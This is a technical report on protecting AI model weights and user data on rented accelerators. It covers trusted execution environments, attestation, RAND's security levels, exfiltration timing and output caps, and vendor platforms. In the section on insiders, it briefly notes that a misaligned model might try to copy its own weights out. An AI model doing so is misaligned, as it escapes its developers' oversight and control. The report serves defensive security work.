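# Protecting AI model weights and training data on cloud accelerators with hardware security

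## What is at risk on a rented accelerator, and the hardware ideas used to protect it

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Large models need many accelerators, and the organisation that trained a model often rents the machines from someone else. Confidential computing is the usual name for features in processors, accelerators and the links between them that hide a running model's contents from the people who operate the rented machines and from anyone who has broken into them.

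A company that rents out accelerators may also compete with its customer. SpaceX develops Grok, a rival to Anthropic's Claude models. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to those two companies.

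Suppose a company has trained a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, for a total of 1 TB. It serves the model to customers on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs in another firm's data centre. Each GPU holds about 125 GB of the model.

### What a thief would copy

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Reproducing them legitimately requires the training data, the methods and a great deal of computing power. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the arrangement of layers and operations that the weights fit into, and a thief might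 infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions, and the owner cannot take it back. Among the leading models of the day, RAND knew of one certain leak and arguably a second, involving models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

RAND considered the size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. This advantage is limited, since a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can carry 1 TB in under 15 minutes.

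Model code is the software that defines the architecture and trains or runs the model, and its value lies mostly in the methods written into it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who obtains the methods can skip years of work on algorithms. Hardware can guard the code on the rented server, but this does less for code than for weights, because the same methods are also in documents, on developers' laptops and in the heads of engineers, who may reveal them in conversation.

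The harm from stolen training data depends on where the data came from. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and a thief could get a good part of that elsewhere. Theft is more harmful when the data is private, such as medical records, bank transactions, or internal correspondence that a firm supplies to adapt a model to its business. The people described in these records are harmed, and the disclosure cannot be undone. Users' prompts to a finished model and its answers carry the same risk.

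### Where the model becomes readable

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Encrypting stored files and network connections is routine, but ordinary encryption does not protect data in use, as the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) explains. The path of the 1 TB model through a conventional server shows why.

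The weights begin as an encrypted file on a storage system. The server fetches the file over an encrypted connection, and software on the main processor decrypts it into the server's memory. The weights are now plaintext, so anyone who can read that memory can read them. The processor sends them, still as plaintext, over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and attached devices. They arrive in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU chip. They stay there for as long as the service runs, while the GPUs multiply them by numbers derived from users' prompts.

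The company that runs the data centre controls the host (the server and its system software). This software includes the hypervisor, which creates and manages the virtual machines that customers rent. On a conventional server, the hypervisor has full access to the memory of those virtual machines and of the GPU. An administrator with the right privileges, or an intruder who has acquired them, can copy the weights from memory without touching the encrypted file or connection.

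Decrypting the weights later, or in smaller pieces, would shorten their exposure but not end it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that a model's operations work directly on the values of the inputs and weights and produce the values of the output. The machine that performs these operations therefore needs all of those values unencrypted.

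### Three parties with different secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the problem as involving three parties. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from everyone else. The data owner sends the prompts and wants to hide both the prompts and the answers. The service provider runs the machines and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see what they have entrusted to it.

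In the example, the model owner is the company that trained the trillion-parameter model, and the service provider is the firm with the data centre. A data owner might be a hospital that sends in patients' notes to be summarised. The hospital has to worry about both other parties, because the model owner's software could log the notes even on a server whose operator can't see them. Hiding the weights and hiding the prompts are separate jobs with separate designs, and a system may do one or both. The roles can also overlap, since a bank that adapts a model with its own records may own both the adapted model and the data.

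### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption could let the server run the model without ever decrypting the data. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. The hospital would encrypt its notes, the server would run the model on the ciphertext, and the hospital would decrypt the summary. The confidentiality of the notes would then depend on the mathematics of the encryption, not on the server's hardware.

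The obstacle is speed. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, in this way. Processing a 128-token prompt took 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight; without encryption, a single H100 needs a small fraction of a second. These times are falling quickly. Two months earlier, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366.4 seconds on one H100 for the same model and prompt length.

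Reading the prompt is also easier than writing an answer. To write one, the server must choose each token and feed it back into the model, and it must do this under encryption too if the hospital is to stay offline meanwhile. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, built a system that does this, and it needed 544 seconds per token on an H100. It ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly a ten-thousandth of the parameters in the example. The example model is 125 times the size of Llama-3-8B, so if the time in *TurboFHE* grew only in proportion to size, eight H100s would take about 53 minutes to read a 128-token prompt. This is a crude extrapolation, but even a time ten times shorter would be too slow for conversation.

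A more basic difficulty for a model owner is that the system of Fan and colleagues encrypts the prompt but leaves the weights on the server in plaintext, as they acknowledge. Encrypting the weights too would turn every multiplication of a known weight by an encrypted number into a multiplication of two encrypted numbers, which takes even more computation. Secure multi-party computation, a different cryptographic method, can hide both the prompt and the model by splitting the calculation between computers that each hold only part of the secret. The computers must exchange large volumes of data throughout the calculation, and security typically depends on the participants not colluding.

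### Trusted execution environments

The values must be plaintext somewhere, and confidential computing is designed to make that place as small and closed as possible. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, defines it as "the protection of data in use" through computation "in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

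A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The Consortium asks for some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code that processes it. Outsiders include the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the administrators, the owner of the building and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. Homomorphic encryption does not provide the assurance about code. A server that computes on ciphertext could run a different calculation from the agreed one, and the encryption alone would not reveal it.

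A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep the service provider from reading a customer's model and data, but it can't stop the provider from switching off the server. The Confidential Computing Consortium leaves attacks on availability out of its threat model.

The protection has to begin in hardware because every layer of a computer depends on the layers below. Whoever controls the hypervisor can bypass an isolation feature in the operating system above it. A feature built into the chip has very little beneath it for an attacker to exploit, and it means the customer no longer has to trust the operating system's developers or the data centre's operators.

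For AI work, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), each confidential VM has its own temporary key, and circuits on the processor encrypt the VM's data on its way to the memory modules and decrypt it on the way back.

A model owner needs proof that isolation is switched on, because a dishonest host could start an ordinary virtual machine, describe it as confidential and collect the weights. The platform therefore takes measurements while the machine starts up. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the software or settings it was computed from. The hardware signs the measurements with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, and the signed statement is called an attestation. The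 model owner compares the measurements with the values that the approved software should produce, and hands over the key to the weights only if they match. The Consortium treats attestation as an optional feature of a TEE, but its definition of confidential computing requires it.

The model owner still has to trust the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. In the example, this consists of the processor and its firmware, everything inside the confidential VM, and the eight GPUs with their firmware. It no longer includes the hypervisor or the administrators, but the model owner must still trust the chip companies. The owner's own program must also be trusted, because the hardware will not stop a bug in it from writing the weights to a log outside the TEE. Gu and colleagues add that the confidential VM deserves particular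 care, because it holds the sensitive data before the GPU does and can configure the GPU. An attacker who takes over the VM has in effect defeated the protection of both.

With these parts in place, the encrypted file goes into a confidential VM, which presents its attestation, receives the key and decrypts the weights in memory that the host can read only as ciphertext. The GPU cannot read that memory either, so on the H100 the VM encrypts the weights again under a key it shares with the GPU and puts them in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both can access. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, which the design treats as untrusted, and decrypts them on arrival. They are then in plaintext in the GPU's own memory, because the GPU cannot compute on them otherwise. A host administrator who dumps the server's memory or records the PCIe traffic gets ciphertext.

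### From processor enclaves to the H100

Intel brought TEEs to its mainstream processors in 2015 with SGX, which protects part of a single program in a region called an enclave. AMD's SEV followed in 2016 and covered whole virtual machines, as Intel's TDX later did. None of these extended protection to GPUs, and Gu and colleagues trace the attempts to do so. Graviton, a 2018 research design, changed the GPU's command processor, which takes in instructions, but its designers could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was proprietary. HIX, in 2019, instead changed the connection between processor and GPU, but it did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or the GPU's memory. Other groups tried to use software alone. NVIDIA, which could change its own chips, built a confidential mode into the H100, the first commercial GPU to have one, and opened it to early users in 2023.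 The H100 still depends on a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor. Gu and colleagues ran their tests on a server with eight H100s, each with 80 GB of memory. The server did not support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they could give a confidential VM only one, while a 1 TB model would have needed thirteen.

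## Deciding which attackers to defend against

The model owner's first task is to list who might try to copy the weights and what each of them can access, because a measure that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. For the trillion-parameter model on eight rented B200s, the possible attackers range from another customer of the data centre to the government of the country where the data centre is located.

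### Who can reach the weights

Another tenant, a customer who rents a virtual machine from the same provider, starts with the least access. The hypervisor keeps tenants apart, so this attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a side channel, a way to infer secrets from effects such as timing. The simplest remedy, which requires no cryptography, is to keep the weights off any machine that other organisations share. RAND advises owners of valuable models to do this, and in the example the model occupies all eight GPUs of its server anyway.

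Intruders who have taken over the host and dishonest administrators at the service provider can do far more. They can read ordinary memory, storage and network traffic, and confidential computing exists mainly to stop them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine and network outside the TEE, including the rest of the server that the TEE runs on. NVIDIA's documentation page *Trust & Threat Model* covers much the same attackers, namely anyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre.

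The administrator of the model owner's own cloud account is easy to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over such an account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the key service's policy so that it decrypts the weights on request. The attacker does not need access to the TEE. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover.

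NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from its threat model. The design should therefore stop a data-centre employee who logs in from a console, but not one who opens the server and fits an interposer (a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot) to record the traffic. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide for practitioners, could mislead buyers on this point because it repeats a statement by the digital-asset custodian Vaultody that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. RAND's 2024 report on model weights noted that confidential computing on GPUs lacked protection against physical attacks.

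A supplier could swap or alter a component before the hardware reaches the service provider. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers parts made in China especially risky but warns that parts from elsewhere may be vulnerable too. The chip vendor has the most power, because it designs the circuits, signs the firmware and vouches for the keys behind every attestation. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that an attacker who can modify the chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other protections. Attestation may not reveal the backdoor, since the altered chip produces the attestation. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, and to inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Such tests can confirm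 that a security feature works, but they are poor at detecting a backdoor designed to stay dormant.

A state can work through any of these people. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company, and roughly averaged their answers. The estimate for bribery was 60 to 80 per cent for a major criminal group and over 80 per cent for the most capable states. The estimate for getting an agent hired was at most 20 per cent for the criminal group but still over 80 per cent for those states.

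A state can also legally order companies in its jurisdiction to help it obtain model weights. Confidential computing limits what such an order can achieve, because a service provider that can't read the weights can't hand them over, although it can let the state's technicians into the building. An order to the chip vendor would be more serious, because accelerators accept firmware that the vendor has signed, and malicious firmware could switch off the memory isolation and falsify the attestation. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but RAND warns that security will be significantly harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services run such operations domestically.

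The model owner's staff need access to do their jobs, and hardware does little to stop them from misusing it. Hardware also protects only the copy inside the TEE. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's experts gave leading state agencies a better than 80 per cent chance of exploiting extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. Thiergart and colleagues count the AI model itself as a possible insider, since a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights out, but their draft has no measures specific to this threat.

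### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defines a security level (SL) for each group. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
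| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months (insiders have fewer resources but more access) | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

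Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of its attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The budgets can be misleading, because a state that has already built its tools spends little to reuse them.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Because they disagree so much, a company's claim to have reached SL4 means little unless the company also names the measures it has taken.

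On rented machines, even an owner who worries only about criminals and insiders seems to need confidential computing, although RAND first asks for it at SL4. SL3 requires that no third-party service have access to the weights, and on a conventional server the service provider has that access. The owner in the example therefore has good reason to use a confidential VM and the GPUs' confidential mode even at SL3.

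RAND intended the levels partly for the safety frameworks in which AI developers commit to stronger protection as their models become more capable. It cites Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework. Such frameworks often defined levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, but in RAND's view they had not yet specified concrete security measures. RAND offered its lists of measures as a rough blueprint and stressed that they were not a standard.

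### What SL4 and SL5 require of the hardware

At SL4, the weights in use must be inside a TEE that meets three conditions:

- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only signed code that auditors have examined in advance. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response.

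The condition on keys is stricter than the usual arrangement, in which an outside service holds the key and releases it after checking an attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 in effect requires the key service to run inside the TEE too. Some virtual-machine TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, so the owner may have to keep one running continuously just to hold the key in its encrypted memory. The audit is needed because an attestation can prove which program is running but not that it is harmless.

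SL4 also requires that the machines holding the weights be used for nothing else, be kept in a room without untrusted devices, and connect to the outside only through simple, special-purpose hardware. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions, though a more customized service might.

RAND offered two options for SL5 in 2024. The weights could stay on a network with no outside connection, or inside a new device modelled on the hardware security module. Companies use these modules, which are sealed boxes, to guard their most valuable cryptographic keys. The new device would run and fine-tune the model but would have no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no such device and wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

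Work published in 2026 has made the requirements more specific. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They want each accelerator to be a security domain of its own, with these abilities:

- It holds a secret identity key that the host cannot read.
- It decides which parts of its memory the host may access, and the host cannot override the decision.
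- It encrypts its links to other accelerators.
- It checks the signature on all code before running it, including the small programs that carry out individual steps of a model's calculation.
- It resists tampering wherever data is in plaintext, including in the computing cores.

They find that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE on the main processor, and because commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. That omission also means the eight B200s in the example cannot reach SL4 as RAND defined it, however carefully the owner configures them.

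Thiergart and colleagues also describe a composition attack, in which a hostile host combines individually permitted operations to move data out. The host might have the accelerator copy weights into the memory where it normally writes its outputs. One defence is firmware that accepts tasks only in an approved order, which Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, demonstrated. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large ones that someone has verified as safe. New hardware features take years to develop, so in their draft Thiergart and colleagues urge AI developers to approach chip vendors while the designs can still be changed.

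RAND has become more optimistic. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, and concludes that they "can be built today with proven technologies". The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified. RAND recommends such centres for national security and emergency response. They are purpose-built, so this conclusion does not apply to eight GPUs in an existing commercial data centre.

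Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, has since written *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which calls for a national effort to reach SL5 and argues that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, attacks will come to cost less than the budgets in RAND's table, and an owner who planned for SL3 attackers may face people with SL4 abilities.

RAND work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the five levels for weights and adds five parallel levels for algorithmic insights, the methods behind a model. An owner might choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the methods. A thief can use stolen weights immediately but needs computing power, data and engineers to apply a stolen method. However, the method can then improve every later model.

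### How long a copy takes

The example model is 1 TB, or eight trillion bits. A thief would need about 2.2 hours to copy it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. The owner has that long to notice the theft and cut the connection.

An attacker may not need the whole file. RAND advises owners to assume that an attacker will copy only four bits of each weight, because models compressed this much still perform well. This halves the example file to 500 GB and the time to copy it at 1 gigabit per second to 67 minutes. Many large models also consist of separate groups of weights, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. RAND thought that stealing as little as a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. Copying a quarter of the compressed file would take less than 17 minutes.

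The owner also has to watch more than one route by which weights or data could leave. IAPS distinguishes the main network, the management network that administrators use to control the machines, and covert channels.

A hard limit on outgoing data would stop an undetected thief from stealing the weights over the network. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that caps total output each year at around 5 per cent of the size of the weights. In the example, this is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to send, and a quarter of the compressed copy would take two and a half years.

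A cap on outgoing data also limits the model's answers, which leave through the same connection. At four or five bytes per token, 1.6 kilobytes per second is roughly 350 tokens per second, enough for about a dozen users who each receive 30 tokens per second. A busy public service would need far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them incredibly useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues make a physical cap central to SL5, but acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than its output. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. They focus mainly on developers that use their models internally for research, which can accept a low cap more easily than companies with paying customers.

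A network cap doesn't stop a person from carrying a disk out of the building, so for isolated networks at SL5, RAND limits all data that leaves, on any medium, to 50 GB a month. A thief who used the whole allowance could still remove the compressed copy of the example model in ten months. RAND also requires several people to review and approve each removal, which matters more than the limit for a model of this size.

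### Recorded thefts and attempts

Very few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND cites two, the Meta and Mistral leaks, which came to light in March 2023 and January 2024.

Attackers have more often reached other systems at large technology companies. RAND cites the Google intrusion disclosed in 2010, in which hackers were able to alter source code, and the theft of Microsoft source code in 2022. Heavy spending on security does not guarantee protection, since RAND's list of severe breaches also includes several US intelligence agencies, US nuclear power plants and the Iranian nuclear programme.

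A TEE around the weights does not protect a company's other systems, which an intruder can use to prepare a further attack. The breach of the password manager LastPass, another of RAND's examples, began on an employee's personal computer, where a media program was missing a security update that had been available for more than two years. An intruder who moved from an employee's computer into the model owner's cloud account could gain control of the key-release policy.

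Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how many successful thefts there have been. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most such intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Theft of weights is also easy to miss, because the original file is still in place and a thief who runs the copy privately gives no sign of having it. RAND therefore relied on expert judgement to estimate what attackers can do, and warned that its estimates may be too low.

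## Choosing a platform that keeps the operator out

A model owner can choose among three broad designs. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's recent GPUs, have a built-in TEE. A provider can also attach an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the main processor. Finally, some clouds, of which Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the best-known example, have built their machines so that their own staff cannot log in. Even NVIDIA's GPUs must be paired with a confidential VM, so their security depends heavily on how the processor isolates that VM.

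### How a processor isolates a confidential VM

A hypervisor hands out physical memory to virtual machines in small blocks called pages, usually of 4 KB, and keeps tables that show where each machine's pages are. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP leave the hypervisor in charge of handing out memory, but stop it from reading a confidential VM's pages or swapping them unnoticed. AMD's version works like this:

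1. The hypervisor asks the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate core on the same chip, to create the VM. The Secure Processor generates a random key for that VM and loads it into the memory controller, where software on the main cores cannot read it.
2. The VM marks each of its pages as private or shared. The memory controller encrypts the private pages with the VM's key. The host can read the shared pages, which the VM uses to exchange data with the outside.
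3. The processor keeps a table with an entry for every page of physical memory. The entry records which VM owns the page and at what address inside that VM it belongs. The hypervisor can assign a new page to the VM, but the VM must accept the page before using it.
4. The processor checks the table when software tries to use a page. It blocks the hypervisor from writing to a private page, and a hypervisor that reads one gets ciphertext. If the hypervisor moves a page or gives it to a second VM, the entry no longer matches, and the first VM's next access fails instead of returning the wrong data.

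Intel gives most of these jobs to the TDX module, a program that Intel signs and that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot access. The module has the processor generate a key for each new VM. It also controls the page tables for private memory and records which VM owns each physical page. The hypervisor must therefore request every change through the module, and cannot assign the same page to two VMs. Host software that reads a private page gets zeros, not ciphertext.

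Researchers have broken both TDX and SEV-SNP, and neither is clearly safer. A renter will usually take whichever the provider offers, and NVIDIA's confidential mode works with either.

The GPU's security depends on this isolation because the confidential VM runs the GPU's driver, checks its attestation and holds the key they share. A host that could read the VM's memory could take that key without attacking the GPU. The VM and GPU exchange data through a staging buffer in shared pages because the GPU lacks the VM's memory key and cannot read its private pages.

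### Three ways to protect the accelerator

An accelerator with its own TEE isolates its memory, switches off its debugging features and signs an attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways for the weights to reach it. The decryption key can go straight to the accelerator, so the host handles only ciphertext and needs no TEE. Or the weights can pass through a TEE on the host's CPU, as they do with the H100. The owner must then also trust the CPU's maker and the VM's operating system, but can keep using familiar software. According to NVIDIA's product page, many workloads need no changes to application code.

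Attaching an ordinary accelerator to a TDX or SEV-SNP machine gives much weaker protection. The accelerator cannot decrypt the data it fetches, so the VM has to put the weights in shared pages as plaintext, where the hypervisor can copy them. In the example, the whole 1 TB would pass through memory that the operator can read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe ways to narrow this gap on purpose-built hardware. The machine can restrict the accelerator to code running on the TEE's own processor cores, and it can reserve regions of memory that one side can only write to and the other can only read from. But the weights still cross the link unencrypted, and both organizations concede that the approach is not airtight. The accelerator must also encrypt and isolate its own memory and disable its debugging tools, which ordinary accelerators may be unable to do. The approach is attractive because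 a provider can use accelerators it already has. It might satisfy an owner who mainly fears other tenants, but not one who fears the operator.

AWS's Nitro System moves storage, networking and management off the main processor onto separate cards, and leaves a small hypervisor with no login for staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS designed it to prevent operator access entirely and wrote that guarantee into its service terms. Outsiders find such a promise hard to check. NCC Group, a security firm engaged by AWS, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine the company's claims. Unlike an attestation, such a review covers the design as it stood on one date, not the particular machine that is about to receive the key.

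AWS also offers attestation through Nitro Enclaves, which split off some of a virtual machine's processor cores and memory into an isolated machine. An enclave has no GPU, so it is better suited to protecting a key or running a small model than to serving a trillion-parameter model.

Nitro's rule against staff access covers any accelerator AWS installs, with no new features needed on the chip. It gives an owner real protection against a dishonest employee, but AWS designs the cards, writes the hypervisor, runs the building and vouches for the result. An owner who fears AWS itself, because it is a competitor or because a government might give it orders, therefore has no independent party to rely on. With an NVIDIA GPU and an Intel processor, a dishonest operator would need a hardware flaw or a chip vendor's help to reach the weights or data.

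For eight rented B200s, the GPUs' own confidential mode is the best of the three designs, and restrictions on the provider's staff are a useful addition. Newer systems extend the protection from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. Patrizio reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026) that it reached CoreWeave's cloud in October 2026. A customer should still ask whether the provider offers the confidential mode on these racks, because the provider may not have switched it on.

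### TPUs, Trainium, Instinct and Ascend

A company that runs one model on several kinds of chip has to protect it on all of them. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, points out that Anthropic uses AWS Trainium, Google TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

Google has protected TPUs in production, but for its own products. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that runs Gemini models on personal data from users' devices. Its CPUs use AMD's TEE. Its TPUs run on what Google calls a hardened platform, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE", available from the sixth TPU generation (Trillium) onward. Nobody can open a command shell on these machines, even in an emergency. Each machine uses keys that Google installed at the factory and tied to its Titan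 security chip to prove what software it is running, and the machines check one another before they exchange data.

Google makes the TPU, operates it and checks the attestation against its own internal reference values. In the first release, outsiders had to rely on published hashes of the software and on an audit. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on the audit, which covered the hardened TPU platform but not the AMD-based one. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

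TPUs do not yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1, so a model owner still cannot rent a confidential one. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), a Google Cloud announcement from June 2026, is consistent with this, as the confidential machines it covers use two kinds of NVIDIA GPU. The H100 was generally available in Confidential Space, Google's service for pooling data between organisations, and the RTX PRO 6000 was in preview.

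AWS puts its Trainium chips in Nitro-based servers, so the rule against staff access also protects Trainium customers. That rule does not provide an encrypted link or an attestation signed by the accelerator, and an owner who needs those should get AWS to confirm them in writing. Owners should be equally careful with AMD's Instinct GPUs, because SEV-SNP on an AMD processor protects the VM's memory but does not by itself protect a GPU in the same server, even one that AMD made. A research design called Honeycomb tried to provide that protection for AMD GPUs by adding a trusted program that checks GPU code before it runs.

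The Huawei researchers who built Ascend-CC have gone further in removing the host's processor from the trusted computing base. *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues) treats the entire host as hostile and trusts only the neural processing unit (NPU), a type of AI accelerator. The prototype runs on Huawei's Ascend 910A. The model owner and the data owner each set up an encrypted channel to the NPU and send ciphertext through the host. Before it decrypts anything, the NPU cuts off the host's access to the memory it will use. As in Ascend-CC, it also checks the list of operations it is about to run. When the calculation ends, the NPU encrypts the result before restoring the host's access.

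Dhar and colleagues did this by changing firmware and software, with no new hardware. An earlier design for Graphcore's accelerators also needed no processor TEE, but it required extensive hardware changes and ruled out interactive use. Apart from a one-time set-up, GuardAIn slowed an eight-billion-parameter model by 0.028 per cent and a much smaller one by 0.91 per cent. These figures are encouraging, but the test was small. The largest model they tried had 13 billion parameters, and the example model would need at least 32 Ascend 910A chips, which hold 32 GB each. Their threat model also excludes side channels. GuardAIn is good evidence that a confidential VM is not strictly necessary, but owners cannot yet rent it.

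### Virtual machine, container or bare metal

NVIDIA offers its confidential mode in several forms, which differ in how much software the owner has to trust. A confidential VM can hold a complete operating system, along with any services and tools the owner installs, and a flaw in any of them might expose the weights.

A confidential container is a smaller confidential VM, so the owner has less software to audit than in a general-purpose VM. Many companies run their software with Kubernetes, which starts and supervises containers (packaged applications) across many servers, in groups called pods. Ordinary pods share the host's operating system kernel. In NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers, each pod instead gets its own lightweight VM, with a kernel, a minimal start-up program, an agent that manages the containers and a component that receives secrets. The VM downloads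 and unpacks the application inside its own protected memory, so the host never handles the unencrypted package.

However, a Kubernetes administrator can normally use the command `kubectl exec` to run programs inside a container. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that this can give the administrator the powers of a root user inside a confidential VM, where the data is in plaintext. If the service provider runs Kubernetes, the operator can therefore regain access to that data.

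In NVIDIA's architecture, the agent inside the VM enforces a fixed policy that can refuse such commands. Schambach and colleagues instead release the keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and disable the tools for copying memory inside the VM. Both approaches are sensible, but the second adds another trusted component, a kernel module that measures the application. NVIDIA also warns that environment variables and configuration files that arrive through Kubernetes remain open to manipulation unless the owner delivers them as sealed secrets.

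In October 2026 NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal, which gives a model developer a dedicated server and control of all the software on it. According to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网), it is intended for AI developers who use other companies' servers. It suits an owner with the staff to run and verify a whole machine. At the same time, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers. The server in the example is neither of these, so the owner should begin with the VM or the container.

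Another choice is whether to share a GPU with other tenants. NVIDIA can divide one GPU into slices for different tenants, which used to make sense for small models that left most of the memory empty. Dhar and colleagues argue that large language models have removed this reason for sharing. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 147 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold, and each slice also gets a smaller share of the memory bandwidth, which slows responses. A GPU with one tenant doesn't need mechanisms to keep tenants apart, so it has fewer places for a flaw. In the example, the choice is already settled because NVIDIA's container architecture requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode, and a job that uses several GPUs must have all of them in one VM.

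### Deployments that protect users' data

In the best-documented deployments, the provider makes its promises to users. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, on servers with its own chips. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone. Apple counts all the software as trusted, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application, although the usual goal is to trust as little software as possible. It subjects all of this software to public inspection and its ban on privileged access.

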